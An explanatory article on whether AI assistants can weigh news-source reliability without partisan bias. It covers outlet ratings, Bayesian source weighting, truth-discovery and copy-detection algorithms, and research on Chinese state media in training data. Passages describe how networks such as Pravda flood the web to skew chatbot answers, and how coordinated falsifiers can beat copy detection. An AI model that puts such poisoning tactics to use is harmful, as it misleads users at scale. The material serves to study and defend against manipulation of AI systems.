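# Can AI assistants correct a skewed information environment by weighing source reliability without partisan bias?

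## Background: how an assistant arrives at an answer about a disputed matter

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each one uses a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. Most assistants can also search the web while they answer. The training text and the search results both come from the public record, which is often a skewed information environment, meaning that it contains too much or too little of some claims or viewpoints for reasons unrelated to their truth.

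An assistant that repeated whatever was most common in such text would pass the skew on to its users. It could do better by giving more weight to reliable sources, meaning those whose reports more often turn out to be accurate. It is unclear whether assistants do this, or whether developers can make them do it. It is also unclear whether anyone can do it without favouring a political side, since outlets differ in politics as well as in accuracy.

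A small but growing minority of people get news from AI assistants. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 US adults, and 15 percent said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Many more see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent come across such summaries at least sometimes. Worldwide, 10 percent of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7 percent, but only 1 percent call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Using AI to get information of any kind is more common. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* found that 38 percent of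 respondents in nine countries had used generative AI this way in the past week, compared with 24 percent in 2025.

About a third of people who get news from chatbots have asked one how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. In the United States, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which 22 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. The parties differ far more on traditional media, which over half of Democrats and roughly a quarter of Republicans trust.

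### From training text to reply

On 17 January 2025 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Russian state media reported that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot training Ukrainians on the F-16 fighter. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, investigated the story for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The Danish Defense Command denied having any such instructor, and until then the name had referred online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots still repeated the story as fact. Suppose a reader asks an assistant, "Who was the Danish pilot killed at Kryvyi Rih?"

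The first influence on the reply is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. This procedure does not reward truth as such, because the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. A model whose training text ended in 2024 would have learned nothing about the pilot, but it would have learned a good deal that makes the story sound plausible, such as the fact that Denmark gave Ukraine F-16s. Later training text would include the story and perhaps the denial, in whatever proportion they appeared on the web. The developer could account for reliability at this stage by leaving out pages from poor outlets, repeating pages from good ones, or keeping each outlet's name attached to its text so that the model could learn whose reports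 others contradict.

In the next step, retrieval, the assistant fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model to use as it answers. The wording of the reader's question can skew the results toward false claims. For example, a search for a Danish pilot killed at Kryvyi Rih best matches pages that tell the false story, because the pilot did not exist and most honest outlets had no reason to write about him.

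An assistant's answer depends heavily on which sources it retrieves. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a February 2026 audit that tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8 percent occurred because the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and another 32.7 percent because it used a related source that reported something different. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always took the right answer from it. Developers could therefore improve answers considerably by ranking reliable pages higher, excluding bad ones, or showing the model a reliability score beside each document.

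But assistants can only rank sources that their software is allowed to fetch. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI attributes this largely to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, which some companies respect more than others. An assistant may therefore omit a reliable source for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Search also does not always reach the obvious authority. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about American elections and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website 39.4 percent of the time.

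Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers, determines what the assistant does with all this. Human graders or other models score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score well. The assistant might name Hansen as the dead man, present the Russian claim and the Danish denial as equally credible, or explain that there was no such pilot. It might also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. The model can learn to favour reliable sources if the graders reward replies that follow them, but it can also learn the graders' own opinions about newspapers in the same way.

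The pilot question is harder than most because it presupposes the falsehood. The Stanford audit also tested this by adding one false detail to questions about US and Canadian news. Four leading models scored between 88 and 96 percent on questions without false details, but on the altered ones Grok 4 fell to 70 percent and GPT-5 to 19 percent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the altered questions correctly, so a model can detect a false detail and still answer incorrectly. Newer models have since replaced these, but detecting false details and answering correctly are still worth measuring separately.

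### Four kinds of skew

The story of the invented pilot spread in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. Sadeghi takes the term from Microsoft researchers, who applied it to topics where the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Weighing sources helps less here, because if every page a search returns is bad, even the least bad one is no basis for an answer. In that case, the assistant should abstain.

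Deliberate flooding relies on volume. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, and Sadeghi argues that it targets search engines and AI models more than human readers. It is awkward to block because it only republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating the same claims from other propaganda outlets. Giving each known site a low score is therefore not enough. The assistant also has to recognise copies of the same report and count them as one.

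Governments that control the media shape the record at its origin by deciding what domestic outlets may print and what they must leave out. When NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine, all but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, identified it as a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's official position. We can't determine the cause from this test. Researchers have found state media in training data, which could explain the reply, but so could a developer's choices in post-training.

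Coverage can be uneven without anyone lying. In the Stanford audit, accuracy averaged 79.3 percent on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent on questions from the other five services. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their searches failed to find the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10 percent, a figure from an English-language industry site, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent. Weighting sources by reliability might not correct such an error, and could make it worse if raters have scored the English site but not the Hindi one. Similarly, in local politics, chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on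 social media, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and campaign strategists have begun to publish material in the formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

### Reliability, leaning and popularity

Weighing sources requires separating an outlet's accuracy from its politics and the size of its audience. Popularity is the easiest to confuse with accuracy because software can count links and repetitions but not true statements. However, popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) observe that social media platforms often amplify low-quality content because like-minded audiences engage with it.

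Political leaning is harder to set aside. It can be measured separately from reliability. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) takes the reliability of the sites that models cite from NewsGuard, and their leaning from the mix of Democrats and Republicans who shared them on Twitter. But *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both ordinary users and experts frequently consider a site's politics when they judge its reliability. It defends the practice, arguing that politics bears on why people create misinformation and is comparatively hard for them to disguise. NewsGuard excludes politics from its criteria, arguing that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections.

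A party newspaper may well be unreliable on its own party's scandals, so a source's political leaning can be a reason to check its claims, though leaning is not itself an error. An assistant shows partisan bias when it gives a source more or less weight than the source's accuracy warrants because of its political side.

### How outlet ratings are made

Nobody has counted all the true and false statements a newspaper has printed, so researchers and developers rely on outlet ratings, which are published scores for the reliability of news sites.

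NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine pass-or-fail tests worth a total of 100 points. Five tests measure credibility and carry 75 points: 22 for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for handling the difference between news and opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other four carry 25 points and measure transparency about owners, advertising, editors and authors. A journalist assesses each site and asks it to comment on any test it is likely to fail, and editors review the result. The company says it covers more than 35,000 sources.

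Researchers commonly treat 60 points as the cutoff for reliability, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does. A site that failed the two most heavily weighted tests and passed the other seven would score exactly 60 and count as reliable. Few such sites can exist, since an outlet that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected should also fail the test on corrections. Still, the score measures a newsroom's conduct, and accuracy is only one part of that.

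Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates outlets separately for factual reporting and for left-right bias. In its *Methodology*, failed fact checks make up 40 percent of the factual rating, sourcing 25 percent, transparency 25 percent and one-sidedness 10 percent. An outlet with ten or more uncorrected failures in five years gets the worst mark on the fact-check part, however much it publishes. A large newsroom that fact-checkers watch closely is therefore at greater risk of that mark than a small one they don't watch.

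The site also publishes an overall "credibility" rating that combines the three properties. Factual reporting earns up to 4 points, closeness to the political centre up to 3, and traffic and age together up to 3. A new outlet with little traffic and a "high" factual rating gets 3 points for its reporting. If the reviewers place it on the left or the right, it gets 1 more point, for a total of 4 and "medium" credibility. If they place it at the centre, it gets 3 more, for a total of 6 and "high" credibility. Outlets on the left and right lose the same number of points, but they lose them because of their politics. For a developer who wants to weigh accuracy, the factual rating is the better choice, although a tenth of it depends on one-sidedness.

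*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) measured how far raters agree by comparing six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 web domains. The raters included the two organisations above, a panel of eight professional fact-checkers, and Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced team of analysts scores individual articles. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The table gives some of the scores, rescaled so that 1 is best. NewsGuard allows only a few of its scores to be published.

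| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The raters agree more on how outlets rank than on the scores themselves. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, a respectable score, while the fact-checkers give it a very low one. Different outlets will therefore pass a cut-off such as 0.60 depending on whose scores one uses.

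The last column is Lin and colleagues' composite. They used a statistical model to fill in the many missing scores, then extracted the single weighted mix of ratings that best captures the differences between outlets. The published composite leaves out NewsGuard's scores because the company does not let others publish aggregates that include them, but the results are very similar with those scores included. The composite accounts for 68 percent of the variation, but the raw correlations are better evidence of agreement because the ratings that went into the composite overlap. Several columns are averages or minimums of other columns, and one of the six sets, a list of unreliable sites called the Iffy index, derives from Media Bias/Fact Check. Some columns also score freedom from political bias, so the composite does not measure accuracy alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias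 common to all the raters would remain in the composite, so the raters' agreement cannot settle the dispute over whether they are fair to both political sides.

These scores rate outlets rather than the individual claims a reader asks about. Microsoft reminds teachers who use NewsGuard's ratings that the Seattle Times, which has a perfect score, often prints opinion pieces. Poorly rated sites also often reprint accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. In the case of the Danish pilot, low ratings for Russian state outlets would have given an assistant good reason for suspicion. But the ratings would not have covered a Pravda site that opened the week before, or the Danish Defense Command, which is not a news outlet and had its own interest in the matter. To get from a record of past errors to a judgment on Jepp Hansen, the assistant needs some rule for combining what several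 sources say with how likely the story was to begin with.

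## Theory: how sources should be weighed

Probability theory provides such a rule. It combines how likely the claim was before anyone reported on it (the prior) with how often each source is right, and gives the degree of belief that the reports justify (the posterior).

### A yes-or-no claim

Suppose a source correctly says whether a claim is true or false with probability r. It then affirms a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r. An affirmation is therefore r/(1 − r) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by that ratio. An affirmation multiplies the odds by 9 if the source is right 90 percent of the time, and by 1.5 if it is right 60 percent of the time. A denial divides the odds by the same ratio.

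If the sources make their errors independently, their ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each source gets a weight:

weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

The posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds, plus the weights of the sources that affirm the claim, minus the weights of those that deny it. A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, compared with 1.39 at 80 percent, 0.85 at 70 percent, 0.41 at 60 percent and zero at 50 percent. A source that is right only 20 percent of the time has a weight of −1.39, so a claim becomes less likely when that source affirms it. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) points out that only a source that guesses at random is useless.

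*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors. The proof assumes that the sources are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence a serious restriction, because one can estimate from data how likely each answer is beforehand.

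Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and one source that is right 90 percent of the time affirms it while three independent sources that are each right 60 percent of the time deny it. The affirmation multiplies the odds by 9 and each denial divides them by 1.5, which leaves odds of 2.67 to 1, or a probability of 73 percent. If every source counted equally, the claim would be rejected three to one. With six independent denials, the odds fall to 0.79 to 1, or 44 percent, so enough weak sources can outweigh a strong one.

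But six independent sources of that quality would all agree only about 5 percent of the time, so unanimity among weak sources is a reason to ask whether they are independent. Berend and Kontorovich's measure of how much each source improves a group's accuracy also reflects how often weak sources disagree. It multiplies a source's weight by the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half, which gives 0.88 for a 90 percent source and 0.04 for a 60 percent one. By that measure, it takes about 22 of the weaker sources to match the stronger one, because on a typical question about nine of the 22 would be wrong and would cancel nine of the others.

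The prior matters as much as the sources. Suppose the chance that a Danish instructor had died at Kryvyi Rih was 5 percent before any outlet reported it. A single report from an outlet that is 90 percent reliable would raise it only to 32 percent. An assistant's prior comes from its training. The rule gives that prior full weight, but the language models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gave it less.

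Using a single score also assumes that a source wrongly affirms claims as often as it wrongly denies them, which probably isn't true of party newspapers. One might report misconduct by its opponents in 90 percent of the cases where it happened and in 60 percent of those where it did not. Its accusations would then multiply the odds of misconduct by only 1.5. A report clearing an opponent would divide the odds by 4, because the newspaper clears opponents in 40 percent of the cases without misconduct and 10 percent of those with it. Treating the two reports differently isn't partisan bias as long as the rates come from the newspaper's record. Li and colleagues describe methods that estimate the two rates separately, for instance from volunteers' reports of whether petrol stations had run out of fuel.

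A source can deserve more weight when a question has several possible answers than when it has only two. Kawada and Kellis show that if a source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers, its weight rises by the logarithm of their number. With ten wrong answers available, a source that is right 60 percent of the time would have a weight of 2.71 instead of 0.41, because it would be unlikely to give any particular wrong answer by accident. The extra weight disappears if the source tends to give the same wrong answer, such as its government's official version, whenever it errs.

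### Copies and common causes

Now suppose the six outlets that deny the claim all reprinted one agency report. They then count as a single 60 percent source, so the odds are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, and the claim has an 86 percent chance of being true. Treating the copies as independent reports would put that chance at 44 percent. An assistant could make this mistake even with perfect reliability ratings for all seven outlets.

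False news often spreads from source to source. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) measured the effect of shared data on websites that publish flight times. The most common answer was correct for 86.4 percent of the items. Several groups of sites shared their data, and one group of four was right only 53 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, the most common answer was correct for 92.7 percent of the items.

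Outlets can also share errors without copying each other. Two newspapers may rely on the same anonymous official, or make the same assumptions about which party lies. Their reports then count as more than one independent report but less than two, and how much more depends on how often the newspapers go wrong together. An outlet's political leaning can help estimate this without favouring either side. If a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper agree about a disputed event, a shared political motive is a less likely explanation than if two newspapers on the same side agree, so the agreement is stronger evidence even if all the newspapers are equally accurate.

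### What a mistaken rating does

Assume again that sources are independent and that a claim starts at even odds. An outlet that is right 80 percent of the time affirms the claim, and one that is right 70 percent of the time denies it. The odds are then 4 divided by 2.33, so the claim has a 63 percent chance of being true. If a rater dislikes the first outlet's politics and scores it at 60 percent, the odds become 1.5 divided by 2.33, and the chance falls to 39 percent. The assistant would tell its user that a probably true claim is probably false, even though it followed the rule correctly. If the first outlet is rated correctly but the second is overrated at 85 percent, the chance falls to 41 percent.

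Raters need not intend any of this. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will rate an outlet that is right 80 percent of the time at only 62 percent, because they will both be right in 56 percent of cases and both wrong in 6 percent. The same judge will rate an outlet that is right 70 percent of the time at 58 percent. If the judge and the outlets make mistakes independently, as the model assumes, the ratings move closer together but keep their order, and the claim in the example still comes out ahead, at 54 percent.

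Political judges are more dangerous because their mistakes are not independent. A judge who gets their opinions from the second outlet will share its errors, so they will nearly always agree with it and rate it close to 100 percent reliable. Adding more judges of the same persuasion would not help because they would share those errors too, just as six copies of a report provide no more evidence than one.

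### Estimating reliability and truth together

The rule requires knowing each source's reliability, which nobody knows exactly. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate it from the sources' disagreements. In the general procedure described by Li and colleagues, the software gives every source a starting weight, usually the same one, and accepts the answer with the most weighted support on each question. It then raises the weights of sources that gave accepted answers, lowers the others, and repeats both steps until little changes.

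Weighing sources by their reliability can give more accurate answers than a majority vote. In an example by Li and colleagues, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians, and two of them list Kenya for Barack Obama. The source that lists Hawaii has the best record on the other five politicians, so its answer can outweigh the other two. The method works here because those two sources make different mistakes on most of the other politicians.

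*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) sets out the formulas of TruthFinder, an early truth discovery algorithm that Yin and colleagues published in 2008. A source's trustworthiness T is the average confidence in its claims, and each source that supports an answer adds −ln(1 − T) to the answer's score. Further steps let similar answers support one another and convert the score into a confidence. Even a source that is right half the time adds 0.69 to the score, whereas its Bayesian weight would be zero. In the earlier example, the 90 percent source would add 2.30 to the claim's score, and the three 60 percent sources would together add 2.75 to the denial's. TruthFinder's basic score would therefore be higher for the denial, while the Bayesian rule gives the claim a 73 percent probability of being true.

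Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple factual claims, such as people's nationalities, from more than two billion pages. Every source started with a default accuracy of 80 percent. The software calculated the probability that each claim was true from the accuracy of the pages that stated it, reset each page's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeated. It estimated the extraction programs' mistakes separately so that they would not count against a website.

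The project scored 119 million pages for accuracy, and the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15 percent for PageRank, and all 15 fell in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 websites with accuracy scores above 90 percent and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Software can therefore distinguish accuracy from popularity across much of the web, at least for simple facts that most pages get right.

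### How agreement can entrench an error

The procedure is circular because it rates sources by the accepted answers and chooses those answers by the sources' ratings. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source A is right about everyone. Sources D and E copied from C and added some errors of their own.

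| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA |
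| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| True accuracy | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Rating after round one | 40% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 80% | |

A simple version of truth discovery rates each source by the share of its answers that the software accepts. In round one all sources have equal weight, so the software accepts the majority's answers, which are wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources C and D get perfect ratings because they agree with the majority on everything. Source A, the only fully accurate one, gets 40 percent.

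In round two, the software counts the votes again with these ratings as weights. For DeWitt, the wrong answer now has 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 votes, and the right one has 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The wrong answer's share of the vote has risen from 60 to 82 percent, so it looks more certain, although the software has received no new evidence about DeWitt. The accepted answers haven't changed, so the ratings stay the same and the procedure stops.

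If most of a country's outlets repeat the government's account of a massacre, software that rates sources by how often they agree with each other would mark down the few that report it accurately, and would then trust them less on other subjects. Such ratings can even do more harm than good. *Integrating Conflicting Data* found that, in simulations where 80 percent of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote, which counts every source equally.

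Equal starting weights make the outcome depend on the majority, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the majority is sometimes wrong. They cite an information-extraction task in which 62 percent of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems. *SLiMFast* (Joglekar, Rekatsinas and colleagues, 2015) proves that software can estimate reliability without any known answers if every source is right more than half the time. An assistant cannot assume this of sources on a topic that propagandists have flooded.

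### Claims that someone has checked

The most direct solution is to judge sources on questions whose answers someone later established independently. In the table above, checking only DeWitt and Halevy would give A and B perfect records and the other three sources no correct answers. Knowledge-Based Trust used Freebase, a large database of facts, in this way. Starting from known facts instead of the default 80 percent reduced the squared error of its main model from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of facts.

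Joglekar and colleagues tested the approach on reports of demonstrations in Africa from 522 news sites. They took the reports from GDELT, an automated catalogue of events, and checked them against ACLED, a database that human researchers maintain. Given the correct answers for 20 percent of the reports, SLiMFast judged 90 percent of the rest correctly. It learns all the weights jointly, so it can account for sites that tend to repeat one another. A method that scored each site on its checked record and then added up the weights as if the sites were independent got only 50 percent right. Many of the false reports were errors by GDELT's software, so the test is weak evidence about the outlets' honesty. It does show that knowing each source's record is not enough when the sources depend on one another.

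A source's record also has to be long enough to estimate its reliability. An outlet that was right on all three of its checked claims would have an estimated reliability of 100 percent and an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich consider a cautious alternative, which sets the weight to the estimated reliability minus one half. A source that is right 90 percent of the time then gets only four times the weight of one that is right 60 percent of the time, so the method makes poor use of an excellent source. A Bayesian estimate is a better compromise. If every reliability is treated as equally likely before any claims are checked, three correct claims out of three give an estimate of 80 percent and a weight of 1.39, and 90 out of 100 give a weight of 2.11.

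This method is harder to apply to political questions because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. If they mostly check claims that look false, an outlet will seem less accurate than it usually is, and if they scrutinize one party's outlets more closely, the scores will be politically biased. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compared twelve truth-discovery methods, found that even the ranking of the methods can be biased when the correct answers are known for only a few questions.

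*From Appearance to Essence* used synthetic data in which the researchers varied how many answers were known, so they could see the bias directly, which nobody can do with real news.

The data used to check sources may be incomplete. Joglekar and colleagues treated every demonstration missing from ACLED as false, so an outlet would have lost credit for correctly reporting a protest that wasn't in the database. Other political claims are never settled. Courts and election officials eventually establish who won a seat, but economists may still disagree decades later about whether a tax cut caused a recession. An outlet can also earn a good record by reporting facts that nobody disputes. Of the 100 high-scoring websites that the Google group examined, 12 had earned their scores largely on trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, might score well by stating that each film is in Hindi.

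### Detecting copies

Software can look for copying by comparing sources' mistakes, because independent sources rarely give the same false answer, even though accurate ones often give the same true answer. *Integrating Conflicting Data* provides a formula for the odds of copying. Suppose independent answers are wrong 20 percent of the time, a copier copies 80 percent of its answers, and each question has 100 possible wrong answers. Each shared true answer then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

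The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote got 71 percent of the author lists right, compared with 79 percent when weighing only the bookshops' accuracy, 83 percent when allowing only for copying between them, and 87 percent when doing both.

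Shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying when the claim is yes-or-no. With only one possible false answer, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400. If two partisan outlets wrongly deny the same scandal, one may have copied the other, or each may have had its own reasons. The software also has to know which answers are false before it can count shared errors, so it can miss the copying that spread a widely believed falsehood. Li and colleagues add that the method fails when sources copy from an accurate one, since they then share few mistakes. In news, agency bylines and identical wording are also clues to copying, and software can use them without knowing which claims are true.

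Determined propagandists can evade detection. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated falsifiers who tried to overturn a true answer given by 25 other sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed when they copied everything from one another. Six succeeded when they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random. Four succeeded when they copied 80 percent of the answers of a source that was accurate about everything else. Overturning five true answers took more than 700 of these careful falsifiers, so the tactic works best for a single important lie. The Pravda network, which republishes other outlets' claims in bulk, resembles the falsifiers who copied everything. A state broadcaster that is accurate about sport and foreign markets but lies about one massacre is harder to catch.

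Google's Knowledge-Based Trust left out copy detection because nobody had yet made it work across billions of pages. An assistant has an easier task, since it needs to compare only the documents it has retrieved for one question, but a handful of documents may share too few errors to reveal copying.

### Reliability by subject

Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Few newspapers fit that assumption, and careful falsifiers exploit it. Li and colleagues describe methods that give a source a separate score for each group of questions, or treat one website as several sources. A state broadcaster could then have a high score for sport and a low one for news about its own army, so accurate football results would no longer make its war reporting more credible.

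Scoring an outlet separately on each subject requires many more checked claims. If an outlet was right on 80 of 100 checked claims, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. If those 100 claims are split equally among ten subjects, the margin for each subject is about 25 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good source from one that is right half the time. Knowledge-Based Trust had the same problem with web pages that contained fewer than five facts, and one version of it merged those pages into larger units.

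Raters also have to divide coverage into subjects, and in politics a source's score can depend on how they do it. Suppose a newspaper reports crime accurately in general but exaggerates crimes by immigrants. If the rater files those stories under crime, hundreds of accurate court reports will outweigh the exaggerated stories. If the rater files them under immigration, the newspaper will score badly on that subject. Raters could therefore choose categories to protect or punish an outlet. To prevent this, they would have to set the categories before seeing the scores and use the same ones for outlets on both sides.

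One compromise is to start an outlet's score on each subject at its overall score and adjust it as claims on that subject are checked. This keeps a few unlucky errors from ruining a score, but the score adjusts slowest where checks are rare. A party newspaper's coverage of its own party's scandals is likely to be checked rarely, so its score on that subject would rest mostly on its record elsewhere.

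## Studies of what models absorb: state media in training data and opinions of news outlets

The weighting rule needs a prior for every claim and a reliability estimate for every source. Unless a developer supplies them, an assistant must learn both from its training text. Thousands of articles that repeat a government's account can raise a model's prior for that account, and articles about a newspaper can shape its estimate of that newspaper's reliability. Researchers have studied these two effects separately.

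### Chinese state media in a training corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough work on the first effect. It contains six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. China is a useful case because its Publicity Department scripts articles for newspapers to print, so researchers can trace the government's wording.

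In the first study, the researchers looked for that wording in CulturaX, a public collection of text for training language models. CulturaX derives from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. Their software compared five-word sequences in these articles with those in nearly 190 million Chinese documents, and counted a document as a match if the overlap reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them showed copying, either from each other or from a common source.

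About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate, but among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. The overall figure therefore understates how much official wording the training data contains on the subjects the government cares about most.

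The researchers also point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because they counted state wording wherever it appeared, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording by the same method, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Only 12.2 percent of the matches were on a known Chinese government or news website, compared with 7.64 percent of all the Chinese documents. This is the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to weigh sources by reliability. The last column of the table follows from these two percentages.

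| Where the document came from | Share of all Chinese documents | Share of matched documents | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known government or news sites | 7.6% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Everywhere else | 92.4% | 87.8% | 1.6% |

If a developer deleted every page from the known sites, the match rate in the remaining text would fall from 1.64 to 1.56 percent, and about 97 percent of the deleted pages would be ones without a match. Some of those pages would still be state-controlled news, since the two sets of articles cover only part of what the government directs. The list of sites is also incomplete, so the true share of matches that come from such sites may be higher than 12 percent. Even if it were twice as high, the filter would miss three-quarters of the matches.

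The ten sites with the most matches include those of the state news agency Xinhua and the central government. They also include the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. The ten account for only about 21,000 matches. Most matching pages share a few passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many are jumbles of unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the main cause of the matches is the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese web.

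Raters will not score the biotechnology company's site as a news outlet, so a developer who wanted to discount this text would have to compare wording, as copy-detection software does, and trace each passage to its origin. The developer would still have to judge whether the company was asserting anything, because opening a notice with an official formula may be only a formality.

### From training text to answers

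OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so in the second study the researchers tested the companies' models for traces of state media. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation came close to the original. Five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases from the other web pages.

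Many of these phrases are slogans about Xi Jinping Thought that appear on so many pages that a model could have learned them without any state newspaper in its training data. The researchers therefore tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. The developers probably trained on the articles themselves. Reproducing the text doesn't show that the articles changed any answers, since a model can complete a slogan and still describe China critically.

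The third study tested that directly. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news. A second received unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and a third received ordinary web pages. All versions then had the same English post-training. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

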